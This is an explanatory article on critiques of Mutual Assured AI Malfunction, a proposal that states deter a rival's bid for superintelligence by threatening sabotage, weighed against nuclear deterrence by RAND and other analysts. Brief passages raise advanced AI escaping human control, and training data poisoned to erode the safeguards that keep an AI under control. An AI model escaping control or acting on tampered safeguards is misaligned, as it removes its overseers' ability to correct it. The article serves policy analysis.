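# Deterrence Scholars' and Defense Analysts' Critiques of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

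## The sabotage proposal and the deterrence ideas behind it

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed condition in which states respond to any rival's bid for unilateral dominance in artificial intelligence with preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The acronym alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear states can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Deterrence specialists began responding to the comparison within days, and they mostly objected to it. Many of them worked at RAND, the American research organization whose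 analysts developed much of nuclear strategy in the 1950s.

MAIM is the deterrence part of a larger strategy, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* divides into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness means not falling behind other countries. Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM the linchpin of the strategy, and the defense analysts have directed most of their criticism at that part.

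### The argument for MAIM

The three authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the RAND writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually requires only that AI match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. But some definitions of AGI come close to what Hendrycks means by superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, requires that AGI be able to improve itself autonomously.

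The argument for MAIM also starts with self-improvement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the dangerous leap to come through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks gave rough numbers in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast episode by Kevin Frazier, Hendrycks and Jen Patja. A leading company might employ about 200 researchers. Once an AI can do their job well, the company could run 100,000 copies at 100 times human speed. By these figures, the company would have 50,000 times the original research labor, although discoveries might not increase in proportion. A lead of a few months could then become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that rivals can no longer resist the leader's aims.

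If the leading state loses control of its superintelligence, the argument goes, everyone is in danger, including its allies. Hendrycks pointed out that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all think developers might lose control of such a process. If the state keeps control, it has a monopoly on superhuman scientists and engineers and can field new weapons faster than anyone else can counter them. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens its position to that of the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Promises of good behavior would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful intent. In both cases, the argument concludes, other states see their survival at stake, so they will move to disable the project before it succeeds.

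The argument predicts domination by one state if engineers solve the control problem and catastrophe if they don't, which makes it harder to reject by taking either side on whether they will. But both predictions assume that superintelligence will arrive abruptly enough to open a gap in power between states, and that leaders will see it coming and believe in it. Much of the criticism targets these two assumptions.

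Hendrycks expects sabotage over AI capabilities that upset the military balance between superpowers. The examples he gave in the interview concern nuclear forces: AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, AI that tracks mobile missile launchers, and a research breakthrough that yields a working missile shield. He does not expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage. AI that helps terrorists make pathogens, for example, threatens all the superpowers and gives them a reason to cooperate. He also offered MAIM as an alternative to a "Manhattan Project" in which the United States would race to build superintelligence first and dictate terms. He thought the American lead over China had become too small for that, and that such a project could not be hidden because satellites would spot the giant data center and people would notice that several hundred researchers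 were missing.

### What made nuclear deterrence stable

A transparent ocean is alarming because of how nuclear deterrence came to work. Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars and would from then on have to be to avert them.

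Large arsenals do not achieve that by themselves. If two countries keep all their nuclear bombers on open airfields, whichever attacks first can destroy the other's force on the ground, and in a crisis both governments know it. A disarming first strike, which strategists also call a "splendid" one, destroys or disables so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot retaliate. Where such a strike looks possible, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack first.

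The remedy was second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. In an interview with the careers and research organization 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani called it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence because it makes a first strike suicidal.

Submarines show how this worked in the Cold War. From 1960 the United States kept submarines with nuclear missiles on patrol. Even if a Soviet first strike had destroyed every American bomber base and missile silo, the submarines would still have been at sea with enough warheads to ruin the Soviet Union's cities. A first strike would therefore have gained the Soviet Union nothing, and Soviet submarines and mobile missiles eventually put the United States in the same position. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whichever superpower attacked could expect the other to destroy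 it in return.

The two sides gained crisis stability, meaning that neither had much to gain by striking first in a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* singles out the American theorist Thomas Schelling as especially concerned with how states behave in such crises. A government that received a false alarm had time to check it, because it could still retaliate if it waited. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers toyed with weapons and doctrines suited to striking first, but adds that their senior leaders always recognized how futile a large nuclear attack would be.

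AI that could find the submarines would remove that assurance, which is why Hendrycks thinks a rival's superintelligence could threaten a nuclear power's survival. MAIM borrows the idea of shared vulnerability from MAD, but under MAD a state deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first to prevent a research and engineering project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They call the nuclear parallel "pedagogical" and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

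### The ladder of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists the possible actions from least to most violent. A state starts with espionage to learn what its rival is doing. It can then covertly spoil the training of a model, openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally strike the facilities physically. In the worst case, the conflict could spread to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks does not expect states to need the most violent actions, and told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless".

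Writers on MAIM disagree about whether to call such actions preventive or preemptive. Mueller defines a preventive attack as one meant to stop a threat that may grow later, and a preemptive attack as one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The distinction matters because, he notes, preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of preventive sabotage in their paper, but Hendrycks and Schmidt called it preemptive in a TIME article for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, and Hendrycks and Khoja use that word too. "Preventive" fits Mueller's definitions better, since training a model does not mean a country is about to attack anyone. Accepting "preemptive" therefore means accepting much of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence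 as an imminent threat and could treat the pursuit of it as an act of war.

Deterrence theorists also distinguish punishment from denial. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm in return, as nuclear retaliation does. Deterrence by denial usually means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example with bunkers and missile defenses. MAIM applies the logic of denial to a project rather than an attack, since leaders who expect their rivals to wreck a bid for superintelligence have less reason to make one. Mueller cautions that denial fails when a state has little to lose by trying, because it may then try even at very poor odds. This caution applies to MAIM too. A frontier AI project is expensive, but most of the money would be spent anyway for commercial reasons, so the extra cost of seeking dominance could look small.

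Mueller applies both terms to a different problem, how a state can protect its own AI projects from sabotage. It can harden its data centers (denial) or threaten to retaliate (punishment). Retaliation requires attribution, which means identifying the attacker. Mueller observes that no country could bomb American data centers anonymously, but a cyberattack or covert sabotage might never be traced to its source. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution is a problem for the victim, not for MAIM, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who would carry it out.

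A threat also needs a red line, a stated or understood act that will trigger a response. Mueller writes that drawing the line precisely can make a threat more credible, but also shows an opponent how close it can safely come. For MAIM, the obvious red line is the start of an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja say *Superintelligence Strategy* names as an activity worth deterring.

### Keeping sabotage within bounds

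By default, states with these motives would sabotage one another by guesswork. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "unstructured preemption" and present measures to make it more stable. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that each could recognize a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war. A state could then respond to a rival's project with increasing interference, each step showing that it was willing to go further. Governments would also tie their threats to specific national security interests and keep discussing where the red lines lie.

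Hendrycks also wants data centers located away from cities, because an attack on a power plant that serves both would cut electricity to homes and hospitals. He compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, a proposal to aim missiles at military bases and spare urban populations. Distance from cities would make sabotage less dangerous to civilians. It would also make sabotage easier to contemplate, which is part of the purpose because the scheme relies on credible threats.

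Transparency is the third element. Hendrycks pointed to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another make inspection flights over their territory, as an example of rivals giving up secrecy for stability. The AI equivalents include verifying the location of advanced chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In the interview, Hendrycks argued that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take many years, damage American competitiveness and make the situation less stable.

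These measures require very different things of governments. A state can describe its own escalation ladder without anyone's permission, but inspections need the rival's consent. Leaving an industry worth many billions of dollars open to attack requires a government willing to impose that risk on private companies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties and that the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can build a better one. Hendrycks allowed that states might eventually accept a superintelligence project run on multilateral terms, with clear sharing of the benefits.

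### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM's proponents make both a forecast and a recommendation, and they move freely between the two. They predict that states will threaten to sabotage a rival that nears superintelligence, and will carry out the threat if necessary. They recommend that governments maintain this condition and take steps to stabilize it.

Even the forecast has stronger and weaker versions. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected it to "become the default regime" as countries recognized the possibility. About two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later", not what Chinese officials were then discussing. He thought the change would come once decision makers accepted that AI might transform the economy within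 the decade. The weakest version is the easiest to defend, but it gives governments the least guidance on what to do now.

Hendrycks and Schmidt made the recommendation most plainly in their TIME essay, where they wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation" and called for expanded American cyberattack capabilities. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, described the paper as a call to action and urged policymakers to carry it out. The threat of retaliation is in tension with Hendrycks and Khoja's later insistence that MAIM does not depend on retaliation at all.

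The forecast and the recommendation require different evidence. The forecast depends on what leaders will come to believe about AI and what their intelligence services and armed forces can do. The recommendation has to be compared with other policies, since a danger can be likely without being worth institutionalizing. Showing that sabotage would be reckless does not show that no state will try it, a point Hendrycks and Khoja stress when they say that complaints about MAIM are often complaints about the race to superintelligence in general. Yet acting on the forecast can make it more likely to come true. If the United States announced that it would sabotage Chinese projects and built the forces to do it, Chinese planners would have good reason to prepare the same in return.

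### The responses

RAND first responded on March 13, 2025, with *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary in which Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that threatening sabotage reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. AI safety researchers also responded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published *Refining MAIM* on April 11. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* broke the argument into three claims and two conclusions so that readers could judge each step separately. In August, AI Frontiers published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, on the difficulty of seeing how far a rival has progressed.

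Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to several of these critics on September 22, 2025, arguing that states will threaten sabotage whether or not it is wise. Their reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the center funds. Two days later, RAND and Perry World House, a policy research center at the University of Pennsylvania, released the volume by Kreps and colleagues. It includes Mueller's chapter and one by the political scientist James Fearon on whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore address the criticism from the spring and summer but not the arguments in those chapters. In November, Perry World House published Erica Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), which cites MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence.

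In 2026 the RAND writers turned to alternatives. Mazarr's essay, from early in the year, proposes mutual restraint and a broad effort to make society and the AI industry harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 27, 2026) also centers on resilience and draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War rivalry.

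Several of the critiques share authors. Mueller co-wrote the first commentary, contributed to the volume and co-wrote the Rideout paper, while Mazarr co-wrote the commentary and then wrote the essay that builds on it. RAND also runs a standing research effort on preventing great-power conflict over advanced AI, described on its *Stability* page. Because these works largely reflect one group developing its position over thirteen months, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among analysts who reached the same view independently. Fearon's chapter gives more independent support, though RAND helped commission it. The defense of MAIM depends on even fewer people, since Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote the original paper, the TIME essay and the reply to critics.

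## The RAND objection that threatening sabotage reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence

The three RAND critics took the danger behind MAIM seriously. Mazarr later wrote that great powers afraid of subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might plausibly feel the same desperation. Mazarr also calls the proposal "compelling" and credits it with starting a necessary debate.

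The RAND authors can therefore accept the forecast that a frightened state might attack. They object to building a policy on such attacks, and to a comparison with MAD that makes the policy look safer than it is. In Mazarr's words, MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." Mazarr and Mueller had both worked on these questions for years. Mueller was the lead author of a 2006 RAND study of preemptive and preventive attack, and MIRI based its own test of MAIM partly on Mazarr's earlier writing about deterrence.

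### Who gains by striking first

Under MAD, neither side had an incentive to strike first, which American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* lists as a condition for lasting stability. MAIM can't meet that condition because its deterrent is itself a first strike, and the strike has to work in order to deter.

Sabotaging an AI project is more like a nuclear counterforce attack, which targets the enemy's weapons, than like nuclear retaliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how a counterforce attack launched without warning could start and end a great-power war within hours. MAIM requires the AI equivalent of this attack to stay feasible, whereas MAD depended on making the nuclear version hopeless.

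Moving missiles to sea made both superpowers safer, but under MAIM, a government that buries its data centers or improves their cybersecurity weakens the arrangement, because its rivals can no longer count on stopping it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become "dangerously unstable."

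Vulnerability did have a place in MAD, though. Each superpower protected its weapons but left its cities exposed, which gave the threat of retaliation its force. A frontier AI data center resembles both an exposed city and a bomber on an open airfield. It is valuable and its owner can't defend it, so a rival's ability to destroy it may make the owner cautious. But it is also the source of the power the rival fears, so its exposure gives the rival a reason to destroy it. Nuclear planners could treat weapons and cities differently, but nobody can do that when a single building serves as both.

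### Punishing an act and preventing one

Under MAD, states may possess nuclear weapons but not use them, whereas under MAIM a rival may not acquire a capability at all. A government retaliating under MAD would be responding to explosions on its own territory, but one carrying out a MAIM threat would be acting on an estimate of what its rival's project might become.

Under MAD, a leader who doubted a warning could wait. Under MAIM, a leader who waits for better evidence may lose the chance to act, but acting without it may mean attacking a harmless project.

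Nuclear policy does include threats against acquisition. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose critique of MAIM builds partly on the RAND commentary, mention in a footnote that building a bomb is itself the red line for a country that is not an officially recognized nuclear power. MAIM resembles that practice more than it resembles the standoff between the superpowers, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas MAIM would direct the same kind of threat at the United States, China and Russia, which do.

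Hendrycks and Schmidt's account of nuclear history raises a similar difficulty. They wrote in TIME that the destabilizing pursuit of nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to the stability of MAD, and that AI might follow a parallel path. But nuclear stability arrived after the Soviet Union had broken the American monopoly and both countries had built forces that could survive an attack. MAIM would try to stop AI rivals before either had the decisive technology. If it worked, they would remain in the period the TIME essay calls destabilizing, when each fears that the other is about to get ahead.

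Rehman and his colleagues also objected that MAIM offers little to a state that complies. Under MAD, a government that refrains from attacking gives up nothing it already has. But a state that halts its AI development under MAIM, they wrote in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, loses essentially as much as one whose program a rival has wrecked, because both lose the program.

For illustration, suppose that a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, a sabotaged bid is worth −2 because of the wasted effort, and giving up is worth 0. The bid is then worth making if its chance of success is greater than 2 in 102, or about 2 percent. One condition on MIRI's checklist for successful deterrence is that the threat must outweigh the potential gain, and in this example the threat falls far short.

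Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would lose much more than its program. It would have to spend heavily on hardening even if nobody attacked, diverting money from research, and it would face increasing interference along the way. If this raised the loss from failure from 2 to 50, the bid would need a one-in-three chance of success. They add that MAIM can be useful without stopping development, for example by pushing a rival toward less dangerous research methods. Their reply fairly answers the commentary's claim that a rival loses as much by halting as by being sabotaged. It also makes MAIM a more modest policy that hinders and redirects the race but may not prevent it.

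### Trading a rook for a queen

In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM argued that MAIM would have something like the second-strike capability in nuclear deterrence. Wrecking a data center does not destroy the victim's missiles or hackers, so the victim can still sabotage the attacker's projects in return. That leaves the question of whether the prospect of such retaliation would deter anyone.

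A nuclear exchange threatened the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal ruin, but in an AI race the state that is ahead has more to lose than the state that is behind. Mueller, citing the commentary, writes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to accept sabotage of its own AI projects in exchange for sabotaging its rival's more valuable ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's AI program is worth 9, the laggard's is worth 5, and sabotage reduces a program's value to 0. Suppose also that each government cares only about the difference between the two programs, since the fear behind MAIM is a fear of falling behind.

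| What happens | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 4 | −4 |
| Leader attacks, laggard does not respond | 9 | −9 |
| Leader attacks, laggard retaliates in kind | 0 | 0 |
| Laggard attacks, leader does not respond | −5 | 5 |
| Laggard attacks, leader retaliates in kind | 0 | 0 |

The leader would gain from attacking the laggard without retaliation, because its payoff would rise from 4 to 9. If it expects retaliation in kind, it does better not to attack, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 0. The laggard starts at −4, so it gains from attacking even if the leader responds by destroying the laggard's whole program, which would leave the laggard at 0.

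Mueller concludes that a leader relying on punishment would have to threaten more than damage to the attacker's AI sector. In the example, the additional harm to the laggard has to exceed 4. If the laggard doubts that the harm will follow, the threat has to be larger. Additional harm of 8 deters only a laggard that thinks it more likely than not, while 400 deters any laggard that puts the chance above 1 percent. Mueller explains the credibility of nuclear threats in the same way, since nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a small chance of it can deter. But he is certain that some attacks are too subtle or limited to carry much risk of a nuclear response. A laggard would have good reason to look for such attacks, although Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

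The example assumes that a government minds each point of its rival's strength as much as it values a point of its own. In ordinary times that is surely too pessimistic, because countries want AI for medicine and commerce whether or not another country has more of it. Let *w* be how much the laggard minds each point of the leader's strength. Peace is then worth 5 − 9*w* to the laggard, and an exchange of sabotage is still worth 0, so the laggard prefers peace when *w* is below 5/9 (about 0.56). The rook-for-queen argument therefore applies only to a laggard that sees the leader's program mostly as a threat.

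Hendrycks expects a laggard to feel that way once a rival begins an intelligence recursion. In that case the asymmetry helps MAIM, because the laggard's threat to sabotage the leader is believable precisely when the leader can't deter it by threatening the same in return. But the threat restrains the leader only if holding back keeps it safe. If the laggard becomes frightened too early, it gains by attacking even a leader that has respected every red line, so the leader has no reason to respect them. For MAIM to work, *w* would have to stay low during normal development and rise sharply at the start of a bid for dominance, and both governments would have to recognize the change when it happened.

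If the two states in the table had to choose without seeing each other's move, each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, so both would attack and end at 0. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, reaches a similar result with a more developed model. Root begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons," repeated rounds of play and preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI.

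Root's model supports both Hendrycks's forecast and the RAND objection. States turn to sabotage, as Hendrycks predicts, but in equilibrium both sides attack, whereas under MAD neither does. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that each side would keep as long as the other kept its own. That claim is too strong, because John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. The worry for MAIM is instead that its equilibrium may consist of attacks.

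### If the leader finishes first

A MAIM threat can expire, unlike a threat of nuclear retaliation. A submarine that could destroy Moscow in March could still do it in April, whatever Soviet engineers accomplished in the meantime. But Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes will be able to prevent the strike, which he calls a veto power over the other side's MAIM strategy. Such a state might, for example, have cyberdefenses that no human team can get through.

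The threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to hurry and to hide its progress, because the threat disappears once the leader has built superintelligence. The laggard doesn't know when that will be, so it has a reason to attack early. A policy meant to discourage a sprint to superintelligence could therefore encourage one as the leader gets close.

This argument holds only if superintelligence quickly produces a working defense, which Mazarr doubts. In the same essay, he predicts that superintelligence will emerge through a long series of small steps, unevenly across fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to become usable. If so, the leading country couldn't suddenly shut out its rivals. His objection is better understood as an argument against MAIM on MAIM's own assumptions, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect an abrupt leap.

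Hendrycks and Khoja say that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, which would leave rivals time to intervene. That timing helps them answer the objection about a veto, but a faster leap still gives rivals more reason to sabotage it and less time to do so. MAIM fits best when progress is fast enough to frighten other governments but slow enough for them to respond.

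### The practical objections

Mazarr restates several practical objections from the commentary. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. No obvious threshold marks the moment to attack, so a standing threat to strike could leave both countries on a hair trigger.

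Some of these objections are in tension. If sabotage is so impractical that nobody would believe the threat, it's less clear why the threat should bring the world close to war. Both claims can be true up to a point. A Chinese government that saw a one-in-five chance of an American attack might well continue its AI program, but it would also have good reason to disperse its data centers and prepare an attack of its own. The threat would then be too weak to stop the project but strong enough to make relations more dangerous. However, the more firmly the critics establish that sabotage would fail, the less tempting a surprise attack should be to a well-informed leader, and the more their fear of sudden war depends on leaders misjudging their chances.

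### Seven conditions for MAD

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives the most systematic comparison of MAIM with MAD. Both writers were connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They assess only whether MAIM is an accurate forecast, not whether it would be desirable, and list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition under MAD | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM |
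|---|---|
| A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line | Missing: progress is gradual, with no equivalent of a launch |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: a state may conceal its project, and outsiders may misjudge how threatening it is |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Forces for retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could break |
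| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: the victim could rebuild data centers or train its models elsewhere |
| Weapons are unlikely to escape control | Uncertain: advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Missing: governments do not yet operate on MAIM principles |

The seven conditions don't carry equal weight. Hendrycks and Khoja object that Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. The commenter who defended MAIM made the related complaint that parts of the essay treat it as a duel between attacking AI systems, when it is about how vulnerable AI projects are to sabotage. They are right at least that MAIM doesn't need attribution.

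The condition that the strike must succeed is harder to dismiss. Sabotage has to work whether or not it is called retaliation, and MAIM depends on its success more than MAD depended on the success of any single missile. A nuclear power could lose most of its warheads and still cause unbearable damage with the rest, but a saboteur that disables most of a rival's data centers may only delay the project. The same commenter conceded that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would succeed make MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thought these problems were not yet serious, because AI companies had such poor security and there were so few frontier data centers, but expected that states would eventually have to deal with them.

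Wildeford and Delaney's best argument is that the country leading in AI could deter the sabotage itself. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to cripple an American AI project would have to consider that possibility, and a missile strike on a data center would be riskier still. China might decide to live with the danger of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. This is the way out of the rook-for-queen problem that Mueller describes, in which the leader threatens something much worse than the loss of the laggard's AI program.

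Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States could reject MAIM by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. The policy would resemble Cold War deterrence more than MAIM does, since it would protect the valuable asset and punish an attack after the fact. It would also leave China facing the prospect of an American monopoly that nobody could interrupt, which MAIM is meant to prevent.

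It is unclear whether such a threat would cover a commercial data center. Rehman, writing alone for the Modern War Institute, observes that private companies develop American AI outside secure government facilities. Washington has not declared particular companies off limits or said that its nuclear umbrella covers their computing infrastructure. He sees this as a dangerous gap in American deterrence that more centralized rivals might exploit. The Manhattan Project did not have this gap because the state ran it in isolation.

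Rehman finds other limits to the nuclear comparison. Everyone could see what the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima, and the political consequences followed quickly. Technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took decades to spread, and a country's ability to absorb them often mattered more than whether it had invented them. If AI follows that pattern, a government could have superintelligence for some time before gaining much power from it, and its rivals would have less reason to panic.

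Rehman writes that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. He worries in particular that an adversary could feed corrupted data to an advanced AI connected to nuclear command systems and damage the safeguards that keep it under control. If corrupted data could do the same to a model in training, covert sabotage could contribute to the loss of control that MAIM is supposed to prevent, a risk that bombing a missile silo does not carry.

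Rehman still recommends careful use of the Cold War nuclear literature on mutual vulnerability, limited war and graduated deterrence. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* belongs to the graduated deterrence tradition and is a more natural borrowing than MAD.

### A shared condition with a different mechanism

The defenders' main answer is that they never claimed MAIM and MAD worked in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents MAIM as a deterrence regime and, in a passage Mazarr quotes, calls it a dynamic similar to MAD because no power dares to grab for a strategic monopoly when doing so would bring a debilitating response. On this reading, the two are alike because states under either one are vulnerable to each other, know it, and avoid what would provoke disaster. Hendrycks and Khoja readily say that the vulnerability arises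 differently in each. They add that MAD has survived considerable strain on its textbook assumptions, including the assumption that leaders are rational.

This answers the objection that MAIM is incoherent because it isn't MAD, but it is less successful as a defense of MAIM's stability. Two countries with all their bombers on open airfields also know they are mutually vulnerable, and their situation is about as dangerous as any in nuclear strategy. Mutual vulnerability was safe under MAD because of secure retaliation, the mechanism that the defenders set aside. If the comparison is only pedagogical, MAD's record of avoiding nuclear war is no evidence that MAIM would avoid an AI war. The case for stability has to rest on MAIM's own measures, such as communication, inspections and graduated sabotage.

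Hendrycks and Khoja also dispute the commentary's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive." They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive party and that its rivals are defending themselves. One can accept this and still hold the RAND objection, which concerns incentives more than blame. A government that expects a first strike has the same reasons to hide its project, speed it up or attack first, whether or not the strike is justified.

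Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument when they hold MAIM to a lower standard than MAD, because they intend it to be temporary, while MAD had to last indefinitely. An arrangement with a 2 percent risk of war each year has about a 10 percent chance of failing within five years and about a 64 percent chance within fifty, so a temporary system can tolerate flaws that a permanent one could not. But a constant yearly risk is a generous assumption for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to cover the period when a rival is closest to superintelligence, when waiting would seem most dangerous to both sides.

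## The view that nuclear weapons leave little reason to attack a rival's AI projects

Waiting is dangerous only if a rival with superintelligence could gravely harm a country that has nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters assume it could, as does Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to win the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents."

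In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon of Stanford University doubts that AGI would help a state take much territory from a nuclear power, or coerce one on matters it considers vital. If he is right, the fear that a rival will reach AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. His argument applies directly to MAIM because he uses "AGI" broadly enough to cover everything from current frontier models to superintelligence.

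### What nuclear weapons do for North Korea

Until 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population. Fearon draws on Schelling's point that nuclear weapons removed this condition, because a state that has them can destroy its opponent's cities even while losing on the battlefield.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and North Korea's economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. In an earlier age it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Today nobody can safely invade it, and American wealth has not given the United States enough leverage to stop its weapons program. Fearon infers that explosive economic growth from AGI would not give a country much military leverage over a nuclear-armed opponent either. He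 acknowledges that the example is imperfect, because Seoul lies close enough to the border for North Korea to threaten it with conventional missiles.

He describes the change as one from wrestling matches to auctions. A strong wrestler can throw a weaker one even if the weaker one cares more about winning. In a war between nuclear powers, the losing side can raise the risk of nuclear escalation or use a few nuclear weapons, and its opponent must then decide whether the prize is worth the danger. Each side is in effect bidding with risk, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. A government fighting for its existence will usually accept more risk than a rival that would merely like to overthrow it. An American superintelligence could therefore make the United States far stronger without making it safe to overthrow the Chinese government.

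Nuclear weapons protect a defender less when it has less at stake. Fearon allows, for example, that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But his claim, like MAIM's argument, is about survival and vital interests.

### The odds of a perfect first strike

A state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense to escape nuclear vulnerability, and Fearon thinks neither is likely.

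A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software, and the people operating them, would have to perform as planned. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators watch it run every day and learn from its failures.

Suppose a strike consists of 1,000 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of complete success is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If each step is 99.99 percent reliable, the chance is about 90 percent. Without realistic tests, no adviser could tell a leader which figure was right, and even the higher one leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

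The example understates the attacker's chances by leaving out backups, which a careful attacker would build in. If the attacker had two independent attempts at every step, each 99.9 percent reliable, the whole strike would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. But backups seldom fail independently. For example, a decoy submarine that fools one satellite will probably fool the next one too.

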